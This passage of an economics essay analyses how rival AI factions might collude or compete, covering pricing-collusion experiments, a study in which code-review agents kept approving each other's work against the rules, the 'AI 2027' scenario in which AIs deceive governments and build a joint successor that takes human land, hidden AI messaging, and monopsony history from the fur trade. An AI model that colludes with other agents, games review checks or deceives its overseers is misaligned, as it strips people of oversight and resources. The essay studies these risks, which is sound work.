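*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested several of the factors that matter in the theory. The AI sellers ran on versions of DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model, and the researchers set each seller's patience by telling it to maximize profit over a longer or shorter period.

Two patient sellers charged about 22% more than the competitive price. The markup fell to 10% when one of them maximized only immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less access to data on its competitor's past prices. A patient language model paired with a simpler learning algorithm didn't sustain collusion either, apparently because the algorithm couldn't interpret the model's attempts to cooperate.

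Adding sellers eventually lowered prices. Three sellers charged 36% above the competitive price, more than two sellers did, though they took longer to settle there. Four charged 11% above it, and five charged 3%. A difference in size between two models had almost no effect. When a model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) competed with one that had 14 billion, the larger model led on price, the smaller one followed, and the markup was 21%.

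For the two factions in the territory, this suggests that a difference in goals may matter less than a difference in patience or information. A faction that wants computing and one that wants factories can both profit from expensive medicine. They would find it harder to collude if one urgently needed money, or if neither could see what the other was charging.

### Rules, enforcement and replacement

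Human owners might tell their systems not to collude. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested this in markets where two AI firms chose how much of several goods to produce. The firms could collude by dividing the goods between them to reduce competition. The study compared firms under no special rules, firms whose instructions banned collusion, and firms under an outside system that examined public market results and imposed penalties, with 90 runs for each condition.

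Severe collusion occurred in 50% of the runs without rules and 5.6% of those with outside enforcement. The written ban produced no reliable improvement. Enforcement worked here because the firms could not attack or disable the enforcer. A human regulator might get similar results as long as the factions could not attack or disable it, but a powerful faction might find a way to do so.

Collusion may continue after the reward that started it is removed. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) studied pairs of agents that reviewed each other's checks of computer code. Under the rules, an agent could approve its partner's work only after seeing the complete record of how the partner had done it. That record was too long to send, so following the rule meant rejecting everything, but approving good work earned points. Cahyono counted a pair as colluding when both agents approved anyway.

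After Cahyono told established pairs that the rewards had stopped, GPT-6-Luna pairs still colluded in 56% of rounds, Gemini pairs in 97% and DeepSeek pairs in 100%. Replacing one agent with a fresh copy once the rewards had stopped ended the pair's collusion because the new agent followed the rule, though the remaining agent often kept breaking it. When the rewards continued, collusion returned in 13 of 15 Gemini pairs that kept one experienced agent, compared with 4 of 15 pairs made up of new agents.

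Erasing both agents' memories ended collusion in every pair, and so did fixing the problem that had caused it. Once the agents could send complete records, they rejected nearly all the faulty work that Cahyono planted. They had been ignoring an impractical rule, which is much less sinister than plotting against a customer. Still, the persistence of their collusion is a warning to anyone who hopes to break up an AI cartel by changing its rewards or replacing one member.

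Most of these models were small or cheap (Lee used the cheapest from each company), and all of the pricing experiments took place in simulated shops. The sellers' goal of making a profit came from their instructions, so the experiments don't show what systems with independent long-term goals would do. The sellers also couldn't solve their problem by seizing a rival's shop.

### Would misaligned AIs ally against humans?

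An alliance to seize power resembles a cartel in that both let rivals gain at outsiders' expense. The essay about the tribe and the two industrial nations argues that misaligned AIs would form such an alliance. Spelled out, its argument needs roughly five premises:

1. Humans hold things that the AIs want, such as land, energy and data centers.
2. None of the AIs values human welfare for its own sake, so each would prefer not to leave humans a share.
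3. The AIs can negotiate with each other faster and more precisely than they can with humans.
4. Together, they could take what humans hold at an acceptable cost.
5. Each AI can trust the others enough to honor the agreed division afterwards.

AIs that are misaligned with one another, as well as with people, can still form an alliance. A faction that wants to fill the territory with computers has no more sympathy for a faction that wants factories than it has for people, but the two can ally if each expects to gain more from dividing the territory than from fighting over it.

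Suppose everything in the territory is worth 100 to whoever controls it. If factions A and B take it together, they destroy 10 and have 90 to divide. If A sides with the humans against B, the harder war destroys 30 and leaves 70. B can therefore offer A up to 90 to betray the humans, while the humans can offer A at most 70 to betray B. If losing would leave B with nothing, B is better off outbidding them.

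The calculation changes if A doubts that B will keep its promise. If A thinks B will cheat it out of everything with probability p, B's best offer is worth only 90(1 − p) to A. If A trusts the humans completely, their offer of 70 is worth more once p exceeds about 22%. The disagreement is therefore largely about trust, because mutual misalignment protects people only if it makes the factions distrust each other more than they distrust people.

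Better communication could build that trust. The essay argues that very capable AIs might hide messages in ordinary text, or reason so similarly that they could coordinate without communicating. Anthropic's price-matching agents coordinated to a modest degree without direct messages. Similar reasoning can also prevent cooperation. When Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can gain by betraying the other, they settled on the same strategy and all betrayed one another at once. Copies of the same Claude model also sabotaged each other when given incompatible tasks.

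One commenter on the essay objected that some AIs would probably be partly aligned with humans and could join them in a coalition against the rest. This rejects the premise that no AI cares about people. Another argued that an AI used for brief, separate tasks, with its memory cleared after each one, would have little chance to conspire. Cahyono's results give this some support, since erasing memory ended collusion. However, a faction that bargains or fights over months must remember what it is doing, so memory clearing would have to be in place before such a faction existed.

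### Why force changes the cartel condition

A cartel member that cheats still has to compete with rivals who can retaliate, whereas a faction that attacks its ally might destroy it and never face retaliation.

Suppose two allied factions each receive half of the territory's output forever. One can attack the other, with a chance q of winning everything and a chance 1 − q of losing everything. The attack destroys a fraction c of the output for good. Attacking pays when

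q(1 − c) > ½

How much a faction values the future does not affect whether it attacks, because the benefits of winning and of loyalty both last forever. If war destroys nothing, a faction will attack whenever its chance of winning is above 50%. If war destroys 30%, that chance must be above 71%. Allied factions are therefore safest from one another when neither can win easily and war would be very destructive. That destruction might also harm the people who live between them.

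The AI Futures Project story relies on this kind of balance. Its two misaligned systems would each prefer to cooperate for as long as that helps and then seize power alone. They therefore mix hundreds of thousands of copies of both systems throughout the Chinese company's operations, so that neither can take over without the other. The story compares this to a corporate merger, but the two systems keep separate goals, so either would have a reason to attack if it stopped needing the other.

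A difference in strength doesn't necessarily prevent a deal. Gatlen's *AI 2027 Response* argues that the cooperation between the American and Chinese systems in *AI 2027* is implausible, partly because one is so much more powerful. Suppose the stronger system has a 90% chance of winning a war that would destroy 30% of the prize. By fighting, it can expect 63% of the original prize, and the weaker system can expect 7%. Both would do better with any division that gives each more than that, such as 80% and 20%. The imbalance affects the terms, but both can gain because a deal saves the 30% that a war would destroy.

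Gatlen's worry becomes stronger if the balance is uncertain or shifting. The two systems might disagree about the 90% figure. Or the stronger one might expect its chance to rise to 99% next year, in which case the weaker one can't rely on today's terms unless something stops the stronger one from reopening them.

### Inspecting each other and building an enforcer

AI systems might be able to read each other's intentions, which human governments can't do. In principle, each faction could show the other its program, which would include a rule to keep the deal if the other's program would keep it too. Each could then detect a planned betrayal by reading the other's program.

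This would require much better inspection than anyone can do now. The behavior of today's models comes from billions of numbers that researchers only partly understand, not from goals written out as readable rules. Even a perfect inspection would not be enough, since a faction could present an honest copy while another copy controlled its weapons. Humans who lacked the tools to check an AI's goals also couldn't verify its promises to them, even if the AIs could verify one another's promises.

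The factions could instead build a third system to enforce their agreement. In the AI Futures Project story, three AIs design such an enforcer, called Consensus-1, to protect their division of space. It must run on most of the world's AI chips to be effective, and making enough chips that can run only Consensus-1 takes almost a year. For the first few months of the treaty, until better ways of checking compliance are ready, the countries involved shut down about 90% of the computing power used for AI and cut the high-speed connections between the remaining chips. The deal survives, but enforcing it takes a lot of time and computing power, even though the AIs in the story are brilliant engineers.

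In the *AI 2027* scenario, each AI persuades its own government in 2028 that the other country is building terrible weapons, and both countries arm themselves. The following year, the AIs propose a peace treaty through their joint successor, Consensus-1, which supposedly wants both America and China to flourish. The governments monitor the replacement of the old chips without realizing that the new system serves a compromise between the AIs.

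Gradual replacement is meant to make cheating unattractive. If one side breaks the treaty when replacement is 30% complete, it has to fight the 30% of its own infrastructure that already runs the new system, as well as all of its adversary's. Each side could hide data centers running its old AI, but the successor would control most of that side's other machines and would search for the hidden ones. Building a successor like this is impossible today, according to the scenario, which assumes that the AIs have learned how to give a new system exactly the goals they choose.

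### A merger of goals

A successor that replaces both factions differs from a cartel because it leaves no separate members who could gain from a betrayal. Members of a cartel keep their own goals, and each would still gain by breaking the agreement if it could get away with it.

The factions would have to choose the successor's goal carefully. Suppose a hectare of land can produce either 3 units of computing or 2 units of factory output. If they tell the successor to maximize the sum, it will use all the land for computing, and the faction that wanted factories will get nothing. If they tell it to maximize the product, it will give half the land to each use. A faction that expected to lose from the chosen formula would have no reason to hand over its machines, so the factions would still have to bargain over the formula before the successor takes control.

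The people between the factions might notice little difference at first, since a cartel and a merged successor would both charge 60 for medicine. But a cartel might break down, and the price could then fall to 20. One member might also secretly offer plant operators more for their electricity. A merged successor has no partner to undercut or outbid it, but it also has no partner to go to war with, which might matter more to people who live near a likely battlefield.

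For a while after the merger in *AI 2027*, people have cures for most diseases and a generous basic income, and many take the lack of any AI treachery as a sign that the systems are safe. When Consensus-1 later has a use for the land they occupy, there is no rival AI left with which they could bargain for protection.

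## Humans as suppliers of labor and land to AI buyers

A supplier with two buyers, such as a dairy farmer near two creameries, can sell to whichever pays more. If one creamery closes, the farmer can still refuse to sell to the other, but the milk will spoil.

Economists call a market with a single buyer a monopsony. The buyer can lower the price by buying less, just as a monopolist can raise it by selling less. If the two AI factions agree not to bid against each other for workers, they form a buyers' cartel and can hold wages down to what a single buyer would pay.

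### How a single buyer lowers pay

Suppose that each worker in the territory produces 30 a month for whichever faction employs them. Some people would work for little, while others have better things to do, so a higher wage attracts more workers. The wage, w, that attracts L workers is

w = 10 + 0.1L

The hundredth worker wants 20 a month and the two-hundredth wants 30.

Competing factions have to pay 30. If faction A paid 25, it would make 5 on each worker, and faction B could hire them all away by paying 26. At 30, 200 people take jobs. Their total surplus, which is their pay minus the least they would have accepted, is ½ × 200 × (30 − 10) = 2,000.

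A cartel does better by hiring fewer people. It can attract 100 workers at a wage of 20 each. The next worker wants 20.10, and if everyone gets the same wage, the cartel must also pay the other 100 an extra 0.10 each. Hiring that worker therefore costs 30.10 and brings in only 30, so the cartel stops at 100 workers, whose surplus is ½ × 100 × (20 − 10) = 500.

AI factions that don't collude might still limit their hiring. If each separately decides how many people to hire, as sellers in Cournot's model decide how much to produce, the result lies between those of collusion and full competition.

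| How the factions hire | Wage | Workers hired | Workers' surplus | Factions' joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bid against each other | 30 | 200 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Choose numbers separately | 23.3 | 133 | 889 | 889 |
| Buyers' cartel | 20 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |

Compared with bidding, the cartel leaves workers 1,500 worse off but the factions only 1,000 better off. Nobody gets the other 500, because 100 people who would have produced more than the pay they asked for don't take jobs.

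A general formula gives the wage that a single buyer pays:

w = MRP × ε / (1 + ε)

The marginal revenue product (MRP), here 30, is what one more worker adds to the buyer's revenue. The elasticity of labor supply, ε, is the percentage by which the number of willing workers rises when the wage rises by 1%. At a wage of 20, a 1% raise is 0.20, which adds two workers to the existing 100, so ε is 2. The wage is therefore 30 × 2/3 = 20, as before.

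The formula follows from the cost of hiring one more person, which is that person's wage, w, plus the raise for everyone else, w/ε. The buyer keeps hiring until this total equals MRP. When a small pay cut would drive most workers away, ε is large and the wage is close to MRP. When ε is 0.5, the wage is a third of MRP. A buyer's power over pay therefore depends on how hard it is for workers to leave, as well as on the number of other buyers.

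Workers' alternatives matter more under a cartel. Suppose that pollution from the factions' factories ruins some farmland, and everyone becomes willing to work for 10 less. Competing factions still pay 30, because each would lose its workers to the other if it paid less. A cartel cuts the wage from 20 to 15, hires 150 people and raises its profit from 1,000 to 2,250. The cartel therefore has a reason to worsen people's disagreement point, while competing factions in this example have none.

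These figures all assume that a worker still produces something a faction wants. If machines could do the same work for less, even fierce competition wouldn't keep the wage at 30.

### Laws against outbidding

A buyers' cartel, like a sellers' cartel, is vulnerable to cheating, because each member can gain by secretly offering more. Planters in the American South faced this problem after the Civil War, when freed workers could leave for a better offer. One planter warned the others that they were putting themselves at their workers' mercy by outbidding one another.

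Southern states responded with anti-enticement laws, which fined employers for hiring workers who were under contract to someone else. In an 1885 Alabama case, William Tarpley hired a farm worker who had left his previous employer more than four months before the contract ended. Tarpley said he hadn't known about the contract, but the state supreme court upheld the verdict against him.

*Recruitment Restrictions and Labor Markets* (Naidu, 2010) uses differences in the fine between states and over time to estimate how the laws affected workers. One part draws on the work histories of 172 black farm workers in Jefferson County, Arkansas, between 1890 and 1937. It compares sharecroppers, who farmed a planter's land for part of the crop and usually had yearly contracts, with other farm workers. Doubling the fine from its average of $126 reduced a sharecropper's chance of moving in a given year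 from 17% to 12%. The higher fine also made sharecroppers less likely to move up to renting or owning land.

Naidu also compared farm wages across 11 Southern states and found that a 10% higher fine lowered them by between 0.1% and 0.2%. This small effect probably understates the harm, because the wage figures were for hired laborers, while the laws mainly restricted sharecroppers. In the 1940 census, the pay of black farm workers rose less with age if they had spent their working lives under higher fines. This makes sense if people usually get raises by moving to better jobs.

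The evidence is limited because the Arkansas fine changed only twice and legislatures didn't set fines at random. But the effect on wages remained in several checks, including ones that accounted for the price of cotton and separate trends in each state.

The laws reduced pay without setting wages, by making it expensive to hire another planter's workers. The two factions could achieve something similar by agreeing not to recruit each other's human employees, even if they never discussed wages. There were too many planters to rely on the threat of a wage war, so they needed courts to punish those who hired away others' workers. For two patient factions, that threat might be enough without a court.

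### Rival fur buyers

The North American fur trade is a longer test, and its buyers were large foreign organizations with better technology than their suppliers. From 1670, the British-chartered Hudson's Bay Company bought beaver pelts from Native trappers and shipped them to Europe for making felt hats. French traders competed with the company until Britain took over New France in 1763. The Montreal-based North West Company was the Hudson's Bay Company's main rival from the late eighteenth century until the two merged in 1821. The merged company was the only buyer in most of its territory until the late 1840s.

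Eighteenth-century trappers were in a good position to refuse an offer. According to the economic historians Carlos and Lewis, trade with Europeans took up at most about a quarter of Native labor. The rest went into hunting, gathering and other traditional work. Because trappers bought no food from the company, they could turn down goods they disliked, take their furs home and still eat.

According to the company's account books, trappers at York Factory, its largest trading post, brought in furs officially valued at 47,656 beaver skins in 1730. In exchange they received goods and gifts officially valued at 33,734 skins, or about 71 skins' worth for every 100 they brought in. Carlos and Lewis (2001) report in *Agents of their Own Desires* that this price index stayed near 70 until French competition arrived in the mid-1730s, then climbed to 115 by the early 1750s.

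Even a sole buyer had to make some effort to please such independent suppliers. Before the French arrived, the company improved the quality of its goods, since trappers often rejected poor ones. Once it had a rival, it began to offer better prices instead.

Prices rose partly because of competition and partly because beaver hats were becoming more popular in Europe. The London price of a pelt rose from about 5 shillings in the 1710s to more than 12 in the 1750s. Comparing three trading posts helps separate the two causes. *Property Rights, Competition and Depletion in the Eighteenth-Century Canadian Fur Trade* (Carlos and Lewis, 1999) finds that the rise in European prices had little effect on what trappers received at Fort Churchill, where the company had no competitor. Trappers got more at York Factory and Fort Albany, where French traders were also buying.

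The timing of the price rise at Fort Albany supports the same conclusion. London prices were mostly higher after 1722, but the post's price index stayed close to 70 until 1731. It jumped to 81 in 1732, when the French trader La Vérendrye entered the area. Three posts are a small sample, and they may have differed in other ways, but the pattern matches monopsony theory.

### What higher prices did to the beaver

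The higher prices led trappers to catch more beavers. Nobody counted the animals at the time, so Carlos and Lewis (1993), in *Indians, the Beaver, and the Bay*, simulated the beaver population around each post. They found that stocks declined at all three, but that trappers overharvested only at York Factory and Fort Albany, the two posts with French competition.

The simulations use a standard equation for the natural growth of an animal population:

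F(X) = aX − bX²

Here X is the number of beavers, a is their fastest possible growth rate, and b measures how much crowding slows them down. If an area can hold at most 100,000 beavers, the population grows fastest at 50,000, so that level allows the largest harvest year after year. After the 1730s, stocks fell to about half that level. In this example, that would leave 25,000 beavers, which could sustain a harvest a quarter smaller than the maximum.

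The company's purchases fell even further. York Factory took in about 31,000 beaver pelts a year for most of the 1730s, but only 18,000 a year in the 1750s. At a price index of 70, the 31,000 pelts would have bought goods officially priced at about 21,700 skins, and at 115, the 18,000 pelts would have bought about 20,700 skins' worth. By this rough calculation, a price rise of nearly two-thirds left trappers with no more income from selling beaver to the company. They also sold other furs, and sold to the French, so their total income may well have risen. They spent a growing share of their income on luxuries.

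Trappers could have limited their catch to protect future income, but Carlos and Lewis explain that native custom made this difficult. Outsiders couldn't hunt on another group's territory for trade, but they could take beaver there for food. This protected people from starvation, but it meant a hunter who spared a beaver couldn't count on finding it there the next year. Higher prices are therefore most dangerous when people sell something that nobody can reserve for later. If trappers could have kept others away from their beavers, they might have gained from the competition for much longer.

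### Liquor, force and a slow merger

Alcohol was a minor item at York Factory in 1740, despite its prominence in popular accounts of the fur trade. Carlos and Lewis calculate that the post sold no more than ten two-ounce drinks per Native adult that year. Alcohol's share of trappers' spending grew as fur prices rose, and from about 1750 it matched or exceeded tobacco's share. Competition may have encouraged this, but trappers also had more to spend.

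The later rivalry between the Hudson's Bay Company and the North West Company was much rougher. The Dictionary of Canadian Biography's *SIMPSON, Sir GEORGE* describes how both companies paid high prices for furs, gave lavish gifts of liquor and intimidated Native people to get them, and sometimes seized each other's furs and trade goods by force. In 1816, Métis hunters working for the North West Company killed 21 settlers at Seven Oaks, in what is now Manitoba. The settlers belonged to a colony founded by Lord Selkirk and the Hudson's Bay Company, and Selkirk retaliated by capturing the North West Company's base at Fort William, as The Canadian Encyclopedia recounts.

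Having two buyers wasn't enough to cause this violence. According to *The Causes and Origins of the North American Fur Trade Rivalry* (Carlos, 1981), the companies competed rather passively at first. The Napoleonic Wars then reduced European demand for furs, and a financial crisis in 1809 and 1810 pushed the Hudson's Bay Company to compete aggressively. A rivalry that starts with better offers can therefore turn violent if the prize shrinks or one side begins to fear for its survival.

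Both companies had an obvious reason to make peace, but they didn't do so until 1821. Carlos and Hoffman (1986), in *The North American Fur Trade*, studied letters from the negotiations, which began in 1804. Neither side had full information about the other, and each committed itself to positions that led talks to break down. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns about the same kinds of bargaining failure for AI systems. The merger eventually maximized the companies' joint profit, but by then the depletion of fur-bearing animals had wasted much of the potential gain.

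### What the merged company did

The new company put George Simpson in charge of its northern territory, and he quickly cut costs. The Encyclopedia of the Great Plains' *SIMPSON, GEORGE (1787-1860)* reports that he closed posts, reduced gifts and credit to trappers, and restricted the use of alcohol in trade. From 1825 to 1860, shareholders received a dividend of at least 10% every year.

Simpson also tried to save the beaver. He encouraged trappers to rotate their hunting grounds and leave the young animals alone, and he opened and closed trading posts to draw hunters away from depleted areas. Conservation was a good investment only where the company could expect to buy the animals it spared. Between the South Saskatchewan and Missouri rivers, where American traders were competing for the same animals, Simpson dropped these measures and set out to create a "fur desert" that would keep the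 Americans away.

This is a worrying precedent for people caught between two AI factions. A faction that expects to remain the only buyer may preserve a forest or a fuel reserve for later use, but one with a rival at the border may prefer to strip it bare, even if local people depend on it.

Low prices could also encourage overhunting. *Provisioning the HBC*, a 2012 article on the trade in bison meat, found that the company drove down the prices it paid Native hunters on the plains after 1821. By the 1830s, pemmican, a mixture of dried meat and fat that fed the fur traders, was worth at most a quarter of what it had been three decades earlier. The company bought selectively and set quotas for each district, which made hunters compete with one another. The article argues that low prices help explain why hunters, who increasingly needed firearms and other European goods, killed more bison.

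In the worked example, people supply less when the price falls, but people who must buy necessities may have to supply more to pay for them. Eighteenth-century beaver trappers had fewer such needs and supplied more when prices rose. A single buyer therefore protects a resource only if the buyer plans to conserve it, because low prices alone don't guarantee protection.

eCampusOntario's *Economics of Fur Trade*, a textbook chapter, argues that the monopoly created by the merger was probably better for First Nations than the competition before it. The monopoly ended a period of bullying and heavy alcohol use, and the company vaccinated Native communities against disease. But the company also kept fur prices low and paid trappers in credit at its own posts, so they couldn't take their earnings elsewhere. *The Hudson's Bay Company's Monopoly (1821-1850)* also reports less violence and alcohol,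 but notes that some historians think trappers paid too much for their goods.

The textbook's conclusion comes from comparing the monopoly with the violent rivalry just before it. The earlier competition with French traders might have been better for trappers than either, at least while the beaver lasted. Carlos and Lewis's price series ends in 1770, so it can't show which period was better. Epidemics also make living standards hard to compare between periods. Smallpox, for example, killed about 18% of the people around York Factory in 1781 and 1782.

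The evidence on alcohol is weak too. In *Alcohol & the Fur Trade*, a letter from May 1822, Simpson guessed that Native people received less than a pint of spirits per man each year. But he was urging his superiors not to restrict the liquor trade, and he also called spirits a principal article of trade on the plains, where a quart of diluted liquor could buy more meat than a bale of cloth.

The monopoly ended partly because the company lost the power to punish competitors. In 1849, it prosecuted four Métis men for trading furs without permission. A jury found the first, Pierre Guillaume Sayer, guilty but recommended no punishment, and the company dropped the other charges. From then on, people understood that anyone could trade.

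### When AI systems bid for land

Land needs separate treatment because nobody can make much more of it and people need somewhere to live even if they have nothing to sell. When two factions bid for a field, its owner gains, but the family renting it may have to leave.

Suppose landlords in the territory own 100 hectares and rent out all of them. At a monthly rent of P per hectare, human tenants want 150 − P hectares. The rent is therefore 50 before the factions arrive. Each hectare is worth 120 a month to either faction.

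If the factions bid against each other, the rent rises to 120 and tenants can afford only 30 hectares. If they form a cartel instead, they take less land to keep the rent down. Taking x hectares raises the rent to 50 + x, so the cartel earns (70 − x)x, which is largest when x is 35. The rent is then 85, and tenants keep 65 hectares.

| Situation | Rent per hectare | Land tenants keep | Landlords' income | Tenants' surplus |
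|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the factions | 50 | 100 hectares | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Buyers' cartel | 85 | 65 hectares | 8,500 | 2,113 |
| Factions bid against each other | 120 | 30 hectares | 12,000 | 450 |

Landlords do best when the factions compete, while tenants do better under a cartel. The difference grows as the factions value land more. If a hectare were worth 150 to each faction, competition would leave tenants with nothing, but a cartel would leave them half.

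Landlords and tenants together have a surplus of 12,450 when the factions compete, up from 10,000 before the factions arrived. Landlords gain 7,000 and tenants lose 4,550, so landlords could compensate their tenants and still be better off, but nothing in the market makes them do so. The total may understate the tenants' loss, because surplus measures what people would pay for land, and a poor family can't offer much even for land it needs to survive.

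Families that own the land they live on are in a safer position, because they can stay when rents rise or take the factions' money and move. But owners need competing buyers to get a good price, and governments have sometimes barred all buyers but one. The blog post *Thinking Like a State* describes how the British Royal Proclamation of 1763 created a monopsony in Native land. In 1823, the US Supreme Court similarly ruled that only the federal government could buy land from Native Americans. Native owners therefore couldn't use a competing offer to bargain for a higher price. The post doesn't estimate how much this lowered the price.

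### Energy, wages and rent together

Electricity divides people in much the same way. When the factions bid against each other for power, plant operators earn more, but a nearby hospital has to match the factions' price or switch off equipment. Unlike land, electricity can become more plentiful if high prices lead people to build new power plants. But new plants take years to build and need land and fuel that the factions may also want.

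If the factions' cartel breaks up, someone who works for a faction and rents land from a human landlord gets a higher wage but pays a higher rent. In the worked examples, the monthly wage rises from 20 to 30, and the monthly rent on a hectare rises from 85 to 120. A worker who rents a tenth of a hectare pays 3.50 more in rent and ends up 6.50 better off, while one who rents half a hectare pays 17.50 more and ends up 7.50 worse off. A retired tenant pays the higher rent without getting the higher wage, and a worker who rents out their own land gains from both increases.

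These people would disagree about whether to break up the cartel, even if none of them cared which faction came out ahead. An organization that tried to bargain for all of them would have to settle that disagreement first.

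## What happens when AI systems stop needing human supply

In the wage example, competing factions paid 30 a month because each worker produced 30 a month for them. Suppose a machine can now do the same work for 12. Neither faction will pay a person more than 12, and at that wage only 20 people want jobs, down from 200. The workers' total surplus falls from 2,000 to 20. Adding ten more factions wouldn't raise the wage, since each could use the machine too.

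Competition among buyers pushes the price of what people supply up to what it is worth to the buyers, but it doesn't make them want it. Mohseni's model shows where this limit lies and how it changes as AI systems become more self-sufficient.

### Where the bidding stops

In the model, humans and an AI divide one unit of resources, such as land and energy. Humans get a share x and the AI keeps 1 − x. The AI doesn't care about people and turns what it keeps into whatever its goal calls for. Its output is

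κ(1 − x) if x is at least x̄

θκ(1 − x) if x is less than x̄

Here κ is the AI's capability, its output per unit of resources when people cooperate. The threshold x̄ is the minimum share needed to keep human labor, institutions and infrastructure running. Below it, people stop contributing and the AI's productivity drops to a fraction θ of κ, where θ measures the AI's independence. At θ = 0 the AI produces nothing without people, and at θ = 1 it is just as productive without them.

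A second threshold, x_h, is the share of resources that makes people as well off as they were before AI. They had all the resources then, but AI lets them get more out of each unit, so a smaller share is enough. If they get four times as much out of each unit, they need a quarter of the resources.

An AI that gives people nothing produces θκ. If it gives them a share x that keeps them working, it produces κ(1 − x), which is more only when x is below 1 − θ. A deal can therefore leave the AI better off than it would be alone, and people better off than before AI, only if

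θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h)

The condition does not depend on how capable the AI is. An AI that becomes a thousand times more capable but still relies on people for half its output will give them as large a share as before.

Suppose factions A and B bid for the people between them, who can work with only one. The winner gives people a share x of its full output κ and keeps κ(1 − x), while the loser has θκ. At θ = 0.5, if A offers people 30%, it keeps 70% of its full output while B has only 50%. B does better by offering 31%, and A then raises its own offer. The bidding stops when the winner keeps only 50%, because winning is then worth no more than losing. At θ = 0.9, the loser still has 90%, so no faction will offer more than 10%, however many are bidding.

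The table assumes that people need a quarter of the resources to match their pre-AI baseline. It uses one of Mohseni's formulas for human welfare, 1 − e^(−4x), in which each extra unit of resources helps less than the one before.

| Independence (θ) | Most that bidding can give people | Their standard of living (before AI = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% of resources | 150 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 137 |
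| 0.75 | 25% | 100 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 52 |

Rivalry between AI systems is very valuable to people in the upper rows. Suppose, as in the first bargaining example, that people would be left with 60 if talks failed. A lone AI with all the bargaining power would offer them just enough to reach 60. At θ = 0.5, a second bidder could raise that to 137. At θ = 0.9, the best possible bid is worth only 52, so people would reject it and the second bidder would not help them.

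Bidding can also end abruptly. If people need 5% of resources to keep working, a smaller share gets no work from them, so the factions offer nothing once θ passes 0.95.

Mohseni ran the model without rival bidders for 16,384 combinations of its parameters. A share that would benefit both sides existed in 62% of them, but people got one in only 37%. The AI's bargaining power accounts for the difference, which competition could close. The percentages depend on the ranges chosen for the parameters, so they aren't probabilities.

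### What could raise or lower the limit

In this model, the losing bidder only loses human help. Real rivals might fear a worse loss, such as losing a vote on who may use the national grid. Suppose each faction could produce 90% of its full output without people, but only 60% if its rival won the vote. Each would then bid up to 40% of its full output for people's support. If either faction could take the grid regardless of the vote, the limit would return to 10%.

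People also have leverage if they can do damage. When they can destroy a fraction γ of the AI's full output, the most it will concede rises from 1 − θ to 1 − θ + γ. A fully independent AI would leave them the quarter they need only if they could destroy more than a quarter of what it could produce. Destroying that much gets harder as the AI grows, because the same sabotage destroys a smaller fraction of its output.

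People get less when AIs don't compete for what they offer. Mohseni notes that AIs that are copies of one model, or that one developer runs, may bargain as one party instead of bidding against each other. People can also lower their own price if groups that offer the same thing undercut each other.

The result on bidding follows from the model, but the rise in θ is an assumption. Mohseni assumes that as AI systems become more capable, they need people less, bargain harder, can hurt people more and suffer less from what people do to them. AI that can do all human work and robots that can run the whole supply chain for computing would end AI systems' dependence on people. If new tasks for people keep appearing, θ may never get close to 1. The sharp threshold x̄ is also a simplification, since farms and power plants would probably decline gradually as people lost resources.

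Because so much depends on θ, Mohseni recommends tracking how much of the labor, chips and power that AI systems use still requires humans. Capability tests alone wouldn't reveal this.

### The argument from comparative advantage

Many economists would object that people can find useful work even if machines are better at everything. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith (2024) accepts that AI may reach that point but makes the same case using comparative advantage, the principle that each producer should do the work for which it gives up the least.

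In an example from Noahpinion, Smith's blog, a human doctor produces $200 of value in an hour's appointment. An AI running on one gigaflop, a unit of computing power, would produce $1,000 in that hour as a doctor but $2,000 as an electrical engineer. Using it for the appointment therefore gives up $1,000 of value, so the human gets the job despite producing a fifth as much as the AI would as a doctor. According to Smith, making AI more plentiful doesn't change this, because a richer society will bid up the price of AI's best uses. As long as computing power is limited, some work will be left for humans.

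The example also shows how small the human contribution may be. The doctor and the AI together produce $2,200, and the AI alone produces $2,000. In the model's terms, θ is about 0.91, so even unlimited bidding would give the doctor at most 9% of the total. More generally, Mohseni notes that comparative advantage shows only that θ is below 1, but people need 1 − θ to exceed the share that restores their baseline.

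Smith names an important exception. Only AI is limited by computing power, but AI and people both need energy and land. Suppose the food, electricity and space that support the doctor for an hour could instead run a fifth of a gigaflop. An AI engineer using that extra computing would produce $400, twice what the doctor does. It would then be more profitable to give those resources to the AI and let the doctor starve. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but cars displaced them by making better use of urban land and of the human effort that had gone into caring for horses.

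How far this exception applies depends on what limits the supply of computing. Smith points out that turning energy into computing is very expensive, and that the cost of a chip factory has tended to double every four years while energy prices have barely moved. If chip factories remain the main obstacle, depriving people of food wouldn't produce much more AI. In a preface to the essay's 2026 republication, however, Smith describes the loss of land and energy as the real economic danger and favors some limit on data centers. The essay assumes that humans own the AI and receive its profits, but neither faction in the territory has human owners. A limit on data centers would help only if somebody could enforce it on the factions.

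Yudkowsky replies more bluntly in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. In his example, two countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and Freedonia makes both faster. Without trade, Freedonia needs 26 hours of labor and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia needs only 25 hours and Sylvania 45, so both gain, as the theory predicts.

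But Freedonia gains only one hour, so it would do better to seize Sylvania's fields if that saved it two. The theory compares trade only with no trade, and assumes that both countries survive and keep what they have. Yudkowsky observes that Europeans often found Native Americans' land more profitable than trade with them. His example disproves the claim that trade must always beat seizure, but it doesn't show which would be better in a particular case. That would depend on the resources that fighting would use up and on how much the land could produce without its people.

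### Wages and the price of computing

Even if people keep their jobs, the cost of replacing them limits their pay. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) studies an economy in which computing can do every kind of work and keeps becoming more plentiful. Some work, such as producing energy, is a bottleneck, which means it has to expand for the economy to keep growing. Other work, such as live performance, is supplementary, and the economy can grow without more of it.

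Comparative advantage might suggest that people should specialize in some of the bottlenecks and leave the rest to AI. That can't last, because the amount of work people can do is fixed. As everything else expanded, their part would hold the economy back, so AI would eventually do that work as well. A worker's wage then approaches

wage = value of one unit of computing × units needed to replace the worker

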